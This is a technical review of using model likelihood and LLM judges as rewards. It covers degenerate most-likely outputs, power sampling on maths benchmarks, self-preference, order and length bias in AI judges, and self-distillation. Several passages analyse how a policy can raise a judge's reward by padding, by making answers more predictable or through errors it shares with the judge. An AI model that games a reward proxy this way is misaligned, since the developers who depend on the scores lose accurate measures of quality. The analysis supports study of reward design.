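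Li, Xu and colleagues add that a second round of the process would change nothing, because the new policy is already optimal for the reward one would extract from it. This holds for a policy that has fully collapsed, but with a KL penalty the first round stops earlier, and a second round that uses the new policy as both scorer and reference sharpens it again. At β = 1, successive rounds produce q², q⁴ and q⁸, and the probability of A rises from 0.66 to 0.87 to 0.98. Their own training run used a KL penalty of weight 0.01. For an undiscounted sum and a penalty anchored at the starting model, that weight makes the optimum the starting model's probability to the power of 101, so a response that began 5% more probable than another ends up about 138 times as probable.

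That run improved the model's mathematics scores, so moving in this direction can evidently help. Swamy and colleagues attribute the usual success of reinforcement learning to tasks where checking an answer is simpler than producing one, which lets a simple reward model narrow the search. A likelihood reward from the same model isn't simpler, since the same function scores and generates the responses. Huang and colleagues attribute the advantage to computation. A model can score a response with little computation even when it would rarely sample it, so training can bring out good answers that the model already rates as likely but seldom writes. They state that this relies on a tacit assumption that the likeliest response is a useful one.

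## Tests of whether likely text is good text

Researchers don't need to train a policy to test the assumption that likely text is useful. They can search for a model's most probable text and read it, or they can have the model score texts of known quality and check whether the better ones score higher. Likelihood does much better on the second test than on the first.

### The likeliest text is often empty

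Translation systems of the 2010s mostly used beam search, which builds several partial translations in parallel and keeps the most likely few after each token. Beam search can miss the most likely complete translation, so it was hard to tell whether a bad output came from the search or from the model. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, resolved this with an exact search. Because each extra token lowers the log-probability, their program could abandon any partial translation that already scored below a complete one. They ran it on 2,169 English sentences with a standard English-to-German model.

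A translation model gave its highest probability to an empty translation for 51.8% of the sentences tested. Exact search, which always finds the likeliest translation, scored 2.1 on BLEU (a measure of overlap with human translations, from 0 to 100). Beam search with ten candidates scored 30.3 because it missed the likeliest translation for 57.7% of the sentences. A stronger model still gave its highest probability to the empty translation for 25.8% of the sentences.

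Length explains most of this. Stahlberg and Byrne repeated the search on about half of the test set with the length fixed to that of the human translation, and exact search then scored 37.9, against 37.0 for ordinary beam search. Dividing the log-probability by length, which needs no human translation, gave 36.4. They concluded that this division doesn't fix the underlying problem, but their results are more favorable to likelihood than that conclusion suggests, because the most likely translations of the right length were good.

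Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, extended the exact search to models with 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 written instructions as prompts. The most likely response was empty for 70.7% of prompts with LLaMA-7B, a pretrained model, but for only 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco, two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. The fine-tuned models still gave other degenerate responses. Alpaca's most likely response to 46 of the prompts was a placeholder meaning "no output", and Guanaco's was often a piece of the prompt.

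They argue that even a perfectly trained model would do this. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and the training data occasionally contain one of ten bad ones instead. Each good abstract has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so a bad one becomes the most likely text once bad abstracts exceed about 8 × 10⁻³⁰ of the data. At that rate, sampling from the model would almost never produce a bad abstract, but a search for the most likely text would always return one. With only 20 good abstracts, bad ones would have to make up a third of the data. This fits the results for LLaMA, where most of the prompts whose most likely response was not empty asked for a single fact.

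The likeliest text can also be better than sampled text. Yoshida and colleagues imagine 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of a spelling mistake. A sampled story has about ten mistakes, while the likeliest story has none, because a word can be misspelled in many ways and each is rare. Maximising likelihood therefore helps when good outputs are few and errors are varied, but does harm when good outputs are numerous and a few bad ones keep recurring.

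### Loops and the likelihood trap

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, studied open-ended writing by having GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web documents. The model wrote 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each of several methods. They counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

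| Method | Perplexity | Repetitive |
|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Likeliest token at each step | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Sampling from the likeliest tokens that make up 95% of the probability | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Human text is far less predictable than the text the maximising methods produced. Beam search repeated itself less with more candidates, but largely because its outputs got shorter. With 64 or more candidates, it tended to stop immediately. Holtzman and colleagues also found that, for most phrases they tried, including randomly chosen ones, each repetition made the next more probable, which keeps a loop going.

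They doubted that larger models would solve the problem, because people avoid stating the obvious and so don't write maximally predictable text. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the related example of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but it comes up only about once in 38,000 attempts, and a typical sequence has around ten tails. The same arithmetic applies to the spelling example. Losing the spelling mistakes does no harm, but losing the less predictable words in prose removes much of the information.

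Loops still occur in newer systems. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) reports that beam search removed them from a deployed system only with a setting that ends the search early. With that setting, 0% of outputs were repetitive, compared with 60% without it. A longer search may give repetitive candidates more time to outscore the others.

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) had 146 crowdworkers rate the quality of 100 continuations, chosen to cover a wide range of likelihoods, on a five-point scale. Ratings rose with log-probability up to −58.09 and then fell, which they call the likelihood trap. In one example, about an American football team, a continuation with a log-probability of −74 read normally, while one at −14 copied the prompt. The exact turning point deserves little weight because each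 point on their curve averages only five texts. If these texts were 30 tokens long, like those in the rest of the study, the turning point corresponds to a perplexity of about 7, well below that of human text in Holtzman and colleagues' experiment.

### Sharper sampling on reasoning problems

Mathematics problems look more like the spelling example, with one right answer and many ways to go wrong. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested whether more likely solutions are better by sampling from a model's distribution raised to a power α. When a frozen model is both scorer and reference, the optimal policy under a likelihood reward is proportional to q^(1 + 1/β), so α = 4 corresponds to β = 1/3. The sampler therefore needs no training to approximate what a fully trained policy would write.

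The sampler works in blocks of 192 tokens. After drafting a block, it picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything after that position. It then keeps or discards the rewrite at random, with a higher chance of keeping rewrites that are likelier under the sharpened distribution. It does this ten times per block and generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

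Sampling from a sharpened distribution over whole texts raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 49.6% to 74.8%. Lowering the sampling temperature, which sharpens each token's distribution separately, achieved 69.0%, so about three quarters of the improvement didn't require scoring whole texts. Reinforcement learning on problems with known answers reached 78.5% on MATH500, but on a set of programming tasks the trained model scored 53.7%, compared with 57.3% for sharper sampling.

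The outputs averaged 679 tokens, compared with 600 for ordinary sampling, even though the score is a plain sum of log-probabilities, which favours shorter text. This is probably because the sampler only considers rewrites that the model itself proposes, and a few attempts per block rarely include an immediate stop. As with beam search, the results may be better because the search is incomplete. Karan and Du found that α = 4 worked best of the values they tried, although accuracy changed little above 2. They warn that maximising likelihood directly is not necessarily optimal for reasoning.

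Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, derived when sharpening helps. Let P be the probability of a correct answer at the current α, and let δ be the average log-probability of correct responses minus that of incorrect ones. Then

dP/dα = P(1 − P) · δ

so a small increase in α helps exactly when correct responses are likelier on average. For very large α, all that matters is whether the single likeliest response is correct. The sign of δ can change along the way, so sharpening may help at first and then hurt.

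On 20 problems from MATH500, they measured accuracy at five values of α from 1 to 16. One problem did best at 16, while another reached perfect accuracy at 2. Using α = 4 for every problem lowered accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points compared with the best value for each problem, and α = 2 lowered it by 13. Their method adjusts α for each problem according to whether the likelier samples also agree on an answer. It reached 81.4% on MATH500 with the same Qwen model, though it also takes a majority vote over its samples, which may account for part of the gain. A likelihood reward with a fixed β doesn't adjust in this way, so it sharpens the model's distribution as strongly on problems where the model is confidently wrong as on others.

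### Likelihood as a quality score

Developers have also used log-probabilities to grade finished text. Yuan, Neubig and Liu's BARTScore (2021) rates a summary or translation by its average log-probability given the source text or a reference text. It can also score the reference given the output. Fu, Ng and colleagues' GPTScore (2023) adds an instruction that names the quality to be judged, such as fluency. Researchers judge these metrics by how well they agree with human ratings, typically of outputs from ordinary systems. Those outputs are mostly in the range where Zhang and colleagues found that quality rises with probability, so good agreement on them doesn't rule out a reversal at higher probabilities.

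*Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) tested a rule that counts an answer as correct if its log-probability is above a threshold. Accuracy improved quickly as the threshold rose to −2.5, then levelled off, and declined above −1.0. At its best, the rule did about as well as asking a model with 3 or 7 billion parameters to judge the answers. The paper concludes that probability works better as a filter against bad answers than as something to maximise. The decline is weak evidence against maximising probability, because a threshold that is too high rejects good answers even when log-probability ranks all answers perfectly.

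A more basic difficulty is that correctness depends on an answer's meaning, which can be worded in many ways, and a likelihood score measures only one wording at a time. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.3 in a single wording and spreads the remaining 0.7 evenly over ten wordings of the right answer. Ordinary sampling is right 70% of the time, but a likelihood score ranks the wrong answer first because each correct wording has a probability of only 0.07. Sharpening with α = 2 lowers accuracy to 35%, and α = 4 lowers it to 3%.

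*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) recounts that Holtzman and colleagues described this splitting of probability between wordings in 2021. Their correction takes the answer's log-probability after the question and subtracts its log-probability after a generic prompt. The difference measures how much the question raised the answer's log-probability. If a stock phrase goes from −5 to −3 and a precise answer goes from −9 to −4, the precise answer scores 5 and the stock phrase scores 2. Zhao and colleagues (2021) similarly estimated a model's bias towards certain answers by giving it an input with no content. Subtraction corrects for common phrasing, but it doesn't add together the probabilities of different wordings. Like the log-ratio reward, it can also rate a very improbable string highly.

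When the answers come from a short list, the probabilities of equivalent wordings can be added together. *RBCorr* (2026) sums the probabilities of "Yes" with and without a leading space, which are different tokens. If these have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.25 and "No" has 0.40, summing changes the verdict from "No" to "Yes", which now has 0.55. This helps with verdicts, but an essay or a chain of thought has too many equivalent wordings to list.

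### The endogenous reward on benchmarks

Li, Xu and colleagues tested their endogenous reward on RM-Bench, a benchmark of paired responses in which a scorer is right if it ranks the better response higher. For a complete response, the endogenous reward is the log-likelihood plus a constant for each prompt. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct both to compute the reward and as the judge in three prompted baselines. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the endogenous reward, the best of these judges and two trained reward models.

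| Scorer | Average | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 70.2 | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 49.4 |
| Prompted judge, probability of "Yes" | 64.6 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 57.8 |
| Skywork-Reward, 8B | 70.1 | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-Reward, 340B | 69.5 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 56.1 |

On average, the endogenous reward clearly beat the judge and tied with the best trained reward model. It was strongest on chat, while both trained models did better on maths and code. It did no better than guessing on the hard pairs, in which the worse response has the more elaborate style.

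Two details limit what the result shows about likelihood. The scorer was an instruction-tuned model already trained on preferences, so the result doesn't test whether pretraining alone produces a good reward. The discounting also favours the start of a response, since at a factor of 0.95 the first 60 tokens carry about 95% of the weight. That may suit safety questions, where a refusal is usually obvious from the first sentence, and may partly explain why maths and code went less well, since an error there can come anywhere.

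The reward responded to instructions. On a set of preferences from different fields, its accuracy on the academic pairs was 76.9% with a prompt describing academic preferences and 32.0% with a prompt for literature and art, so the wrong instructions can reverse the ranking. Li, Xu and colleagues describe all these experiments as initial.

### Why a separate scoring head generalises better

A standard reward model and a log-probability reward can start from the same language model and train on the same preference pairs with the same loss. The standard model computes its score by applying a separate final layer, called a head, to the network's internal vector for the whole response. The log-probability reward uses the log-ratio of the response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin,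 Lin and colleagues, 2025) investigates why the log-probability reward usually ranks new responses less accurately than the standard model.

The explanation concerns what one training step does to responses outside the training data. With a separate head, the step raises the score of any response whose internal vector resembles that of the preferred response. Such vectors reflect meaning, so paraphrases benefit. With log-probabilities, the effect also depends on whether the tokens match. For a token u in the new response and a token v in the preferred one, the step multiplies the similarity of their contexts by

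[1 if u = v, otherwise 0] − p(u) − p(v) + Σ p(w)p′(w)

where p(u) is the probability of u in v's context, p(v) is the probability of v in u's context, and the sum runs over the vocabulary, with p and p′ as the two contexts' distributions. Suppose both contexts give "pumps" 0.5, "circulates" 0.3 and a third word 0.2. The sum is 0.38. If the preferred response says "pumps", the factor is 0.38 for another "pumps" and −0.42 for "circulates". Training on one good wording can therefore lower the reward for another. The analysis holds the internal vectors fixed, but the experiments do not.

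In a controlled experiment, four small models learned to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed. A reward from a separate head and a reward based on log-probabilities both ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the separate head was still always right, but the log-probability reward was right about 2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so it had learned to rank the paraphrases backwards.

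Larger experiments used six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of preference data.

| Training data | Test responses | Separate head | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Same kind | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
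| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The disadvantage is therefore specific to changes in wording, since log-probabilities did as well or better when the subject changed. Razin and colleagues also ruled out the explanation that log-probability rewards do worse because the same model has to both generate and check answers. In a task of finding a route that visits every point of a graph once, such a reward recognised correct routes with 99.3% accuracy, although the model couldn't produce any. A reward based on the probability of "Yes" behaved like the separate head.

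These results don't transfer directly to a frozen scorer that has only been pretrained, because all the models had trained on preference pairs and that training caused the reversal. A pretraining corpus contains both "pumps" and "circulates" in similar sentences, so a pretrained model learns to expect both. It still divides its probability between them, but there is no reason to expect it to rank paraphrases backwards. The risk should be greater for a scorer fine-tuned on a small set of answers, because that training also raises the probability of one wording and so lowers the probability of its alternatives.

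### What ranking tests leave out

Ranking accuracy measures only which response scores higher. Razin and colleagues note that the size of the difference also matters for reinforcement learning, because a policy learns little from a reward that barely varies between responses. Two rewards with equal accuracy may therefore train a policy at very different speeds. In their experiments, the separate head produced larger differences in reward between responses.

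Ranking tests also use existing responses, while fine-tuning searches for the responses that score highest. Picking the best-scoring of N samples is a mild form of this search. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) compared several scores for picking the sample. With 16 or more samples, perplexity generally did worse than measures of how concentrated the model's whole next-token distribution is. On a set of maths problems, the scores other than the paper's own tended to favour longer responses.

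Zhang and colleagues' data suggest how quickly this kind of selection can go wrong. Less than 0.5% of ordinary samples lay beyond the point where ratings started to fall. At 0.5%, a test that compares two samples per prompt would include such a text in about 1% of pairs, too few to affect its accuracy much. Choosing the most likely sample would select such a text 8% of the time from 16 samples, 27% from 64, and 99% from 1,000. Reinforcement learning can go further than any of these, because each update makes high-scoring texts more common among the next samples.

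## Audits of bias in AI judges

Developers who distrust likelihood as a measure of quality can instead ask a model to judge responses and use the probability of a token such as "Yes" or "A" as the reward. To audit such a judge, researchers change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of two responses, and measure how much the verdict changes. Bias toward a position is easy to test this way, and bias toward a length or style is harder. A judge's bias toward its own responses is the hardest to test, because a good model's responses are often better than the alternatives.

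### Order, length and style

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues did much of the early work on bias in AI judges in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). GPT-4's verdicts matched people's 80–85% of the time, about as often as people matched one another (81–82%). But the judges tended to favour longer responses and responses in a particular position in the prompt.

Newer models still have the order bias. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked current models to choose between two research proposals. Swapping the order of the proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, and models with larger changes tended to agree less with human experts. Lee and colleagues also measured an order bias in the judges that labelled their training data.

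The usual correction for position bias is to show the judge the two responses in both orders and average its probabilities. Suppose an unbiased judge would give the better response log-odds of 0.5, and the bias adds 0.5 when that response comes first and subtracts 0.5 when it comes second. The judge then gives it a probability of 0.73 in one order and 0.50 in the other. The average is 0.62, almost exactly what the unbiased judge would give. If the shift is 3 instead of 0.5, the two probabilities are 0.97 and 0.08, and they average 0.52. The better response still scores higher, but by so little that a policy would learn slowly from the difference. Scoring one response at a time avoids this bias.

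Length bias cannot be corrected as cleanly, because longer responses sometimes contain more information. Saito and colleagues (2023) compared the error rates of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on longer and shorter responses. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) limited the length of responses and swapped their positions, but notes that other biases may have remained, such as a preference for answers that appeal to an authority. A judge's bias towards length is the opposite of a summed log-likelihood's bias towards short outputs, so using the judge's verdict as the reward removes the incentive to write nothing but may introduce an incentive to pad.

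Style can also mislead a judge. On RM-Bench, the best prompted judge that Li, Xu and colleagues tried was less accurate than usual when the worse response in a pair had the more elaborate style.

### Preference for the judge's own answers

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had models judge summaries of news articles. They found a correlation between a model's ability to recognise its own summaries and its preference for them. They did not compare the models' verdicts with human ones, so some of that preference may have reflected real differences in quality.

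Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, added a comparison with human preferences. They used 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models, and had eight of the models judge the same pairs. They scored each response by the probability of the token "A" or "B", averaged over both orders of the answers, so they audited the same quantity that a developer would use as a reward. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. They define self-preference bias as the difference between these two rates, which is 0.52.

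In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5 listed some, while GPT-4 first explained that as a language model it couldn't see the user's surroundings. People preferred GPT-3.5's list, but GPT-4 chose its own answer when judging the two.

Errors in the human labels can make an unbiased judge look biased on this measure. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs that included one. Suppose its answer is really better in 90% of pairs and a human rater picks the wrong answer 10% of the time. Half of the pairs that GPT-4 appears to lose are then rating errors. A perfect judge would agree with people on 50% of the apparent losses and 99% of the apparent wins, so its measured bias would be 0.49. An error rate of 10% is realistic, since two independent raters who each make that many errors agree 82% of the time, as people did in the study by Zheng and colleagues.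 By the same arithmetic, an unbiased model whose answers usually lose would get a negative score, which may be why three of the weaker models seemed to undervalue their own answers.

### Tests with independent labels

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 judges decide whether responses met specific criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas" or passing a particular software test. They counted how often each judge passed a response that had in fact failed, then divided the judge's rate for its own responses by its average rate for responses from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

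On the programming tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave correct verdicts 97% of the time, yet its ratio was 20. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.78, and Qwen 3 235B had 0.83, which is not significantly different from 1. On the instructions about format, only two of the 12 judges had a ratio significantly above 1. GPT-5's ratio there was 1.47, with a confidence interval from 0.48 to 2.53.

The ratio of 20 could have causes other than favouritism. GPT-5 presumably fails mostly on hard problems, where wrong code looks right, while weaker models also fail on easy ones. Pombal and colleagues report that judges still favour their own responses after controlling for difficulty. A model that misunderstands a problem while writing code may also misunderstand it while checking. That wouldn't be a preference for its own work, but it would do the same harm when used as a reward, because the judge would reward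 the policy for errors they share.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for the difficulty of each question. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, and recorded the probability the judge gave to its own answer when comparing the two. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference, and recorded the probability the judge gave to that answer. They counted only the excess of the first probability over the second as self-preference.

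| Judge | Task | Probability for own worse answer | Excess over other models' worse answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | General knowledge (MMLU) | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General knowledge (MMLU) | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Mathematics (MATH500) | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Mathematics (MATH500) | 28.3% | −2.1 points |
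| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | −22.8 points |

Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have reported exceeded the control. Most of the rest came from judges that couldn't tell good answers from bad ones on questions they had got wrong. When one of Panickssery and colleagues' experiments was repeated (last row), the effect reversed. GPT-4 was more lenient towards other models' bad summaries than towards its own, at least according to GPT-5's labels of which summaries were bad.

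Judges vary a good deal, and those with a negative excess pull the average down. Qwen2.5-72B kept between 31% and 40% of its apparent self-preference on mathematics, general knowledge and programming, although the mathematics figure comes from only 20 questions. Larger models tended to have more self-preference. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, also found that more capable models were often no less biased, and sometimes more so. They treated answers as equal in quality if GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored them within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale, and subtracted a baseline measured on comparisons that did not include the judge's own answers. This works for open-ended questions, but the two scoring models may share biases with the judges under test. Human experts agreed with 79.8% of the quality classifications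 on deliberately difficult cases.

Having judges reason more does not reliably reduce self-preference. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not reduce it on the formatting task, and in Roytburg and colleagues' tests, a written chain of thought reduced it in some models but increased it in Qwen models. Having the judge compare responses on one quality at a time worked better, reducing self-preference by an average of 31.5% in Yang, Hu and colleagues' experiments.

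### Do judges favour text they find likely?

These judges were not told which answers were their own. Wataoka and colleagues suggested that a judge could favour its own answers without recognising them. A model's own answers have low perplexity under that model, so a judge that favours low-perplexity text in general will also favour its own answers.

For each of the same Chatbot Arena pairs, Wataoka and colleagues computed the perplexity of both responses under the judge, given the prompt, and took the difference. They grouped the pairs by this difference and compared how often the judge and people chose the first response in each group. For four of the six judges they tested, low perplexity helped a response more with the judge than with people. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 models showed the same pattern.

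They then separated the pairs that contained the judge's own response from those that didn't. When the difference in perplexity was the same, four of the six judges chose their own responses about as often as they chose other models' responses. All the judges gave their own responses a lower perplexity on average, so a preference for low-perplexity text would lead them to favor their own.

This evidence is suggestive but correlational. Nobody changed a text's perplexity while keeping everything else the same, and a text that a judge finds predictable may also be clearer, or closer to the style the judge's developers trained it to prefer. Errors in the human labels also flatten the human curve. If people pick the wrong response 10% of the time, a response that is better in 90% of pairs wins only 82% of them, so a more consistent judge would have a steeper curve even without any bias. The biggest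 gap is that Wataoka and colleagues couldn't test their explanation on GPT-4, the judge with the highest bias score, because OpenAI did not make its perplexities available.

Later evidence suggests that perplexity only partly explains judges' bias. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) studied judges that compare answers in different languages. A judge's preference correlated with the difference in log-perplexity between the answers at only about −0.3 to −0.4, so a linear relationship accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when it was also in English.

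If judges favor low-perplexity text and their own text has the lowest perplexity, they should give their own bad answers more probability than other models' bad answers. In Roytburg and colleagues' control, the larger Qwen models did this, but GPT-4 did the opposite on summaries. Language models also wrote the control answers, so the difference in perplexity may have been too small to matter much in some of these comparisons.

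Even a modest bias toward predictable answers matters when a judge's verdicts are used as a reward. Suppose two answers are equally good, with mean log-probabilities of −0.60 and −1.20 under the judge, and the judge's log-odds of preferring one answer to the other equal the difference in quality plus the difference in mean log-probability. The judge then chooses the more predictable answer 65% of the time. Its reward in effect includes a likelihood term that the developer did not ask for and whose weight nobody set. A policy that can't improve its answers can still raise its reward by making them more predictable. Asking for a verdict may therefore reduce the bias of a raw likelihood score, but it does not necessarily remove it.

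The two explanations of self-preference also have different consequences for training. If a judge recognises its own style and adds a fixed bonus, the bonus largely cancels when the policy is a copy of the judge, because the same policy wrote all the responses to a prompt and the update depends only on how they compare. A bonus for low perplexity doesn't cancel, because it varies between responses. Like a likelihood reward, it favours the policy's most typical responses. Most of these audits compare different models, and a fixed bonus would still distort a leaderboard of that kind, so the audits may not show which form of self-preference matters most for rewards.

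### Related models and panels of judges

Judges can also favour models related to them. Researchers call this preference leakage, especially when the judge or a closely related model produced some of the other model's training data. Pombal and colleagues found similar results for a judge's own responses and for those of models in the same family. They add that most models are probably related to some degree, through similar training data or distillation, and that there is no agreed way to measure this.

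The perplexity explanation predicts that a judge will also favor answers from a student fine-tuned on its outputs. This fine-tuning makes the student more likely to write text to which the judge assigns high probability, so the student's answers should benefit from the same bias even if they aren't copies of the judge's. Using a different model as the judge is therefore a weak safeguard if the policy learned from that judge's outputs.

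A panel of judges from different families is the most common remedy. Pombal and colleagues combined five judges by majority vote on the formatting task. This maintained or improved accuracy and reduced self-preference, but did not eliminate it. Including accurate judges mattered more than including varied ones, and dropping criteria on which the judges often disagreed also helped. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with human-written criteria, GPT-5 still overestimated its own score by about 4 points relative to a panel, and the largest distortion for any model was about 10 points. Criteria about communication and emergency referrals were more vulnerable than criteria about accuracy. A majority vote can't correct a preference that all the judges share, and language models trained on much the same web text probably agree a good deal about which phrasing is likely.

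### Judging research proposals

Removing these biases would not give a judge expertise it lacks. Baig and colleagues tested judges on proposals for AI safety research, where no program can check the answer. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6 from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher reported strong confidence and gave scores at least two points apart.

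The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Each model's figure is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so Fable 5 was only just above chance and the test couldn't distinguish the others from guessing. The human figure is an estimate because different people had often scored the two proposals in a pair. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

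Some of the models' errors were systematic. Each proposal answered a motivating question, and judges were told not to focus on how well it did so. When both proposals in a pair answered the same question, the models still relied on the question in 42% of their written justifications. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If that figure and the overall 60% come from comparable runs, it got only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs right, which is worse than guessing. Removing the question from the prompt raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

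### How human raters compare

Human judgement is also a poor standard in this area. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers in Baig and colleagues' study agreed on only 53% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The 77% match with human labels applies to pairs selected because one researcher had a clear preference. On the full set of proposals, a model could not have matched human labels nearly as often, however good its judgement.

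Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Different expectations about how techniques or future AI systems would behave accounted for 23%, and different weights on importance, novelty and feasibility for 21%. After discussion, agreement was 68% on the judgements that researchers made with strong confidence. Discussion can correct a misreading but is less likely to settle a difference in values, and a judge doesn't settle one by always giving the same answer.

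Human raters also have biases that adding more raters won't remove. Ziegler and colleagues' labellers seem to have used copied sentences as a quick sign of accuracy, and the policy learned to copy. People also seem to have favoured low-perplexity responses in Wataoka and colleagues' data, though less strongly than most of the AI judges did. AI judges are far cheaper than human raters. Yang, Hu and colleagues paid $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 responses, and estimated that human annotation would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. The low price makes it practical to query a judge millions of times during training, but repeated queries to one frozen judge average out only its random errors, not its preference for predictable text or for length.

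## Training on scores from another version of the same model

The easiest scorer to obtain for a training run is another copy of the policy's own model. A frozen, identical copy can only push the policy towards outputs that were already likely. A copy trained on extra text or fine-tuned further gives different scores, and the policy can learn from the difference. Researchers have also trained models without outside information, using the model's own confidence as the reward.

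### A copy with extra text in its prompt

This line of work began as a way to get rid of long prompts. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) gave a model a prompt full of example conversations with a helpful assistant, then trained the same model to reproduce the resulting token probabilities without the prompt, a method called context distillation. *Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) applied the idea to task instructions and step-by-step reasoning. In this early work, the unprompted model learned from existing text or from the prompted model's outputs, but not from its own outputs.

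In January 2026, three papers described versions in which the student trains on its own outputs, now usually called on-policy self-distillation. The student first answers a question x unaided. A copy of the model then reads the question together with some extra text c, and computes the probability of each token in the student's answer. The reward for a token is

log π(yₜ | x, c, y₁…ₜ₋₁) − log π(yₜ | x, y₁…ₜ₋₁)

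which is positive if the extra text makes the token more likely. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), the extra text is a verified solution. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use a demonstration of a good answer. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use feedback on the student's attempt, such as an error message.

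In one of Hübotter and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-8B had to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. It wrote a correct function, then received feedback to leave out n. The feedback did not specify which tokens were wrong, but with it in the prompt, the copy gave a lower probability to the tokens that put n in the range, while the rewards for the other tokens stayed near zero.

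Shenfeld and colleagues justify the reward by assuming that a model that has read a good demonstration behaves like the best policy close to the current one. They checked this on a tool-use benchmark, where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made the right tool call 42% of the time unaided and 100% of the time after reading a demonstration. The 100% is weak evidence because the demonstration reveals the right call. They also read 50 of the prompted model's chains of thought and found valid reasoning in all of them, which is more convincing.

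Neither group kept strictly to the log-ratio reward, which corresponds to minimising reverse KL. Shenfeld and colleagues got their best results with forward KL at each token, and Hübotter and colleagues used a symmetric divergence because it made training more stable. Their results are therefore evidence about closely related objectives.

In one experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. After supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers, the model got 80% of direct questions fully right, and 80% of questions that used the new facts indirectly. After self-distillation, it got 89% and 98%. In another experiment, they trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model, on medical answers that came without reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its responses by almost a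 third, because the model learned to imitate short answers. Self-distillation raised its accuracy to 43.7% and shortened its responses by 9%.

These gains don't seem to come from sharpening alone. A sharpened model beats its base model on a single attempt but loses that lead when both get many attempts, because it keeps repeating the same high-probability answers. On the skills that Shenfeld and colleagues taught, the trained model kept its lead over the base model for up to 128 attempts per problem.

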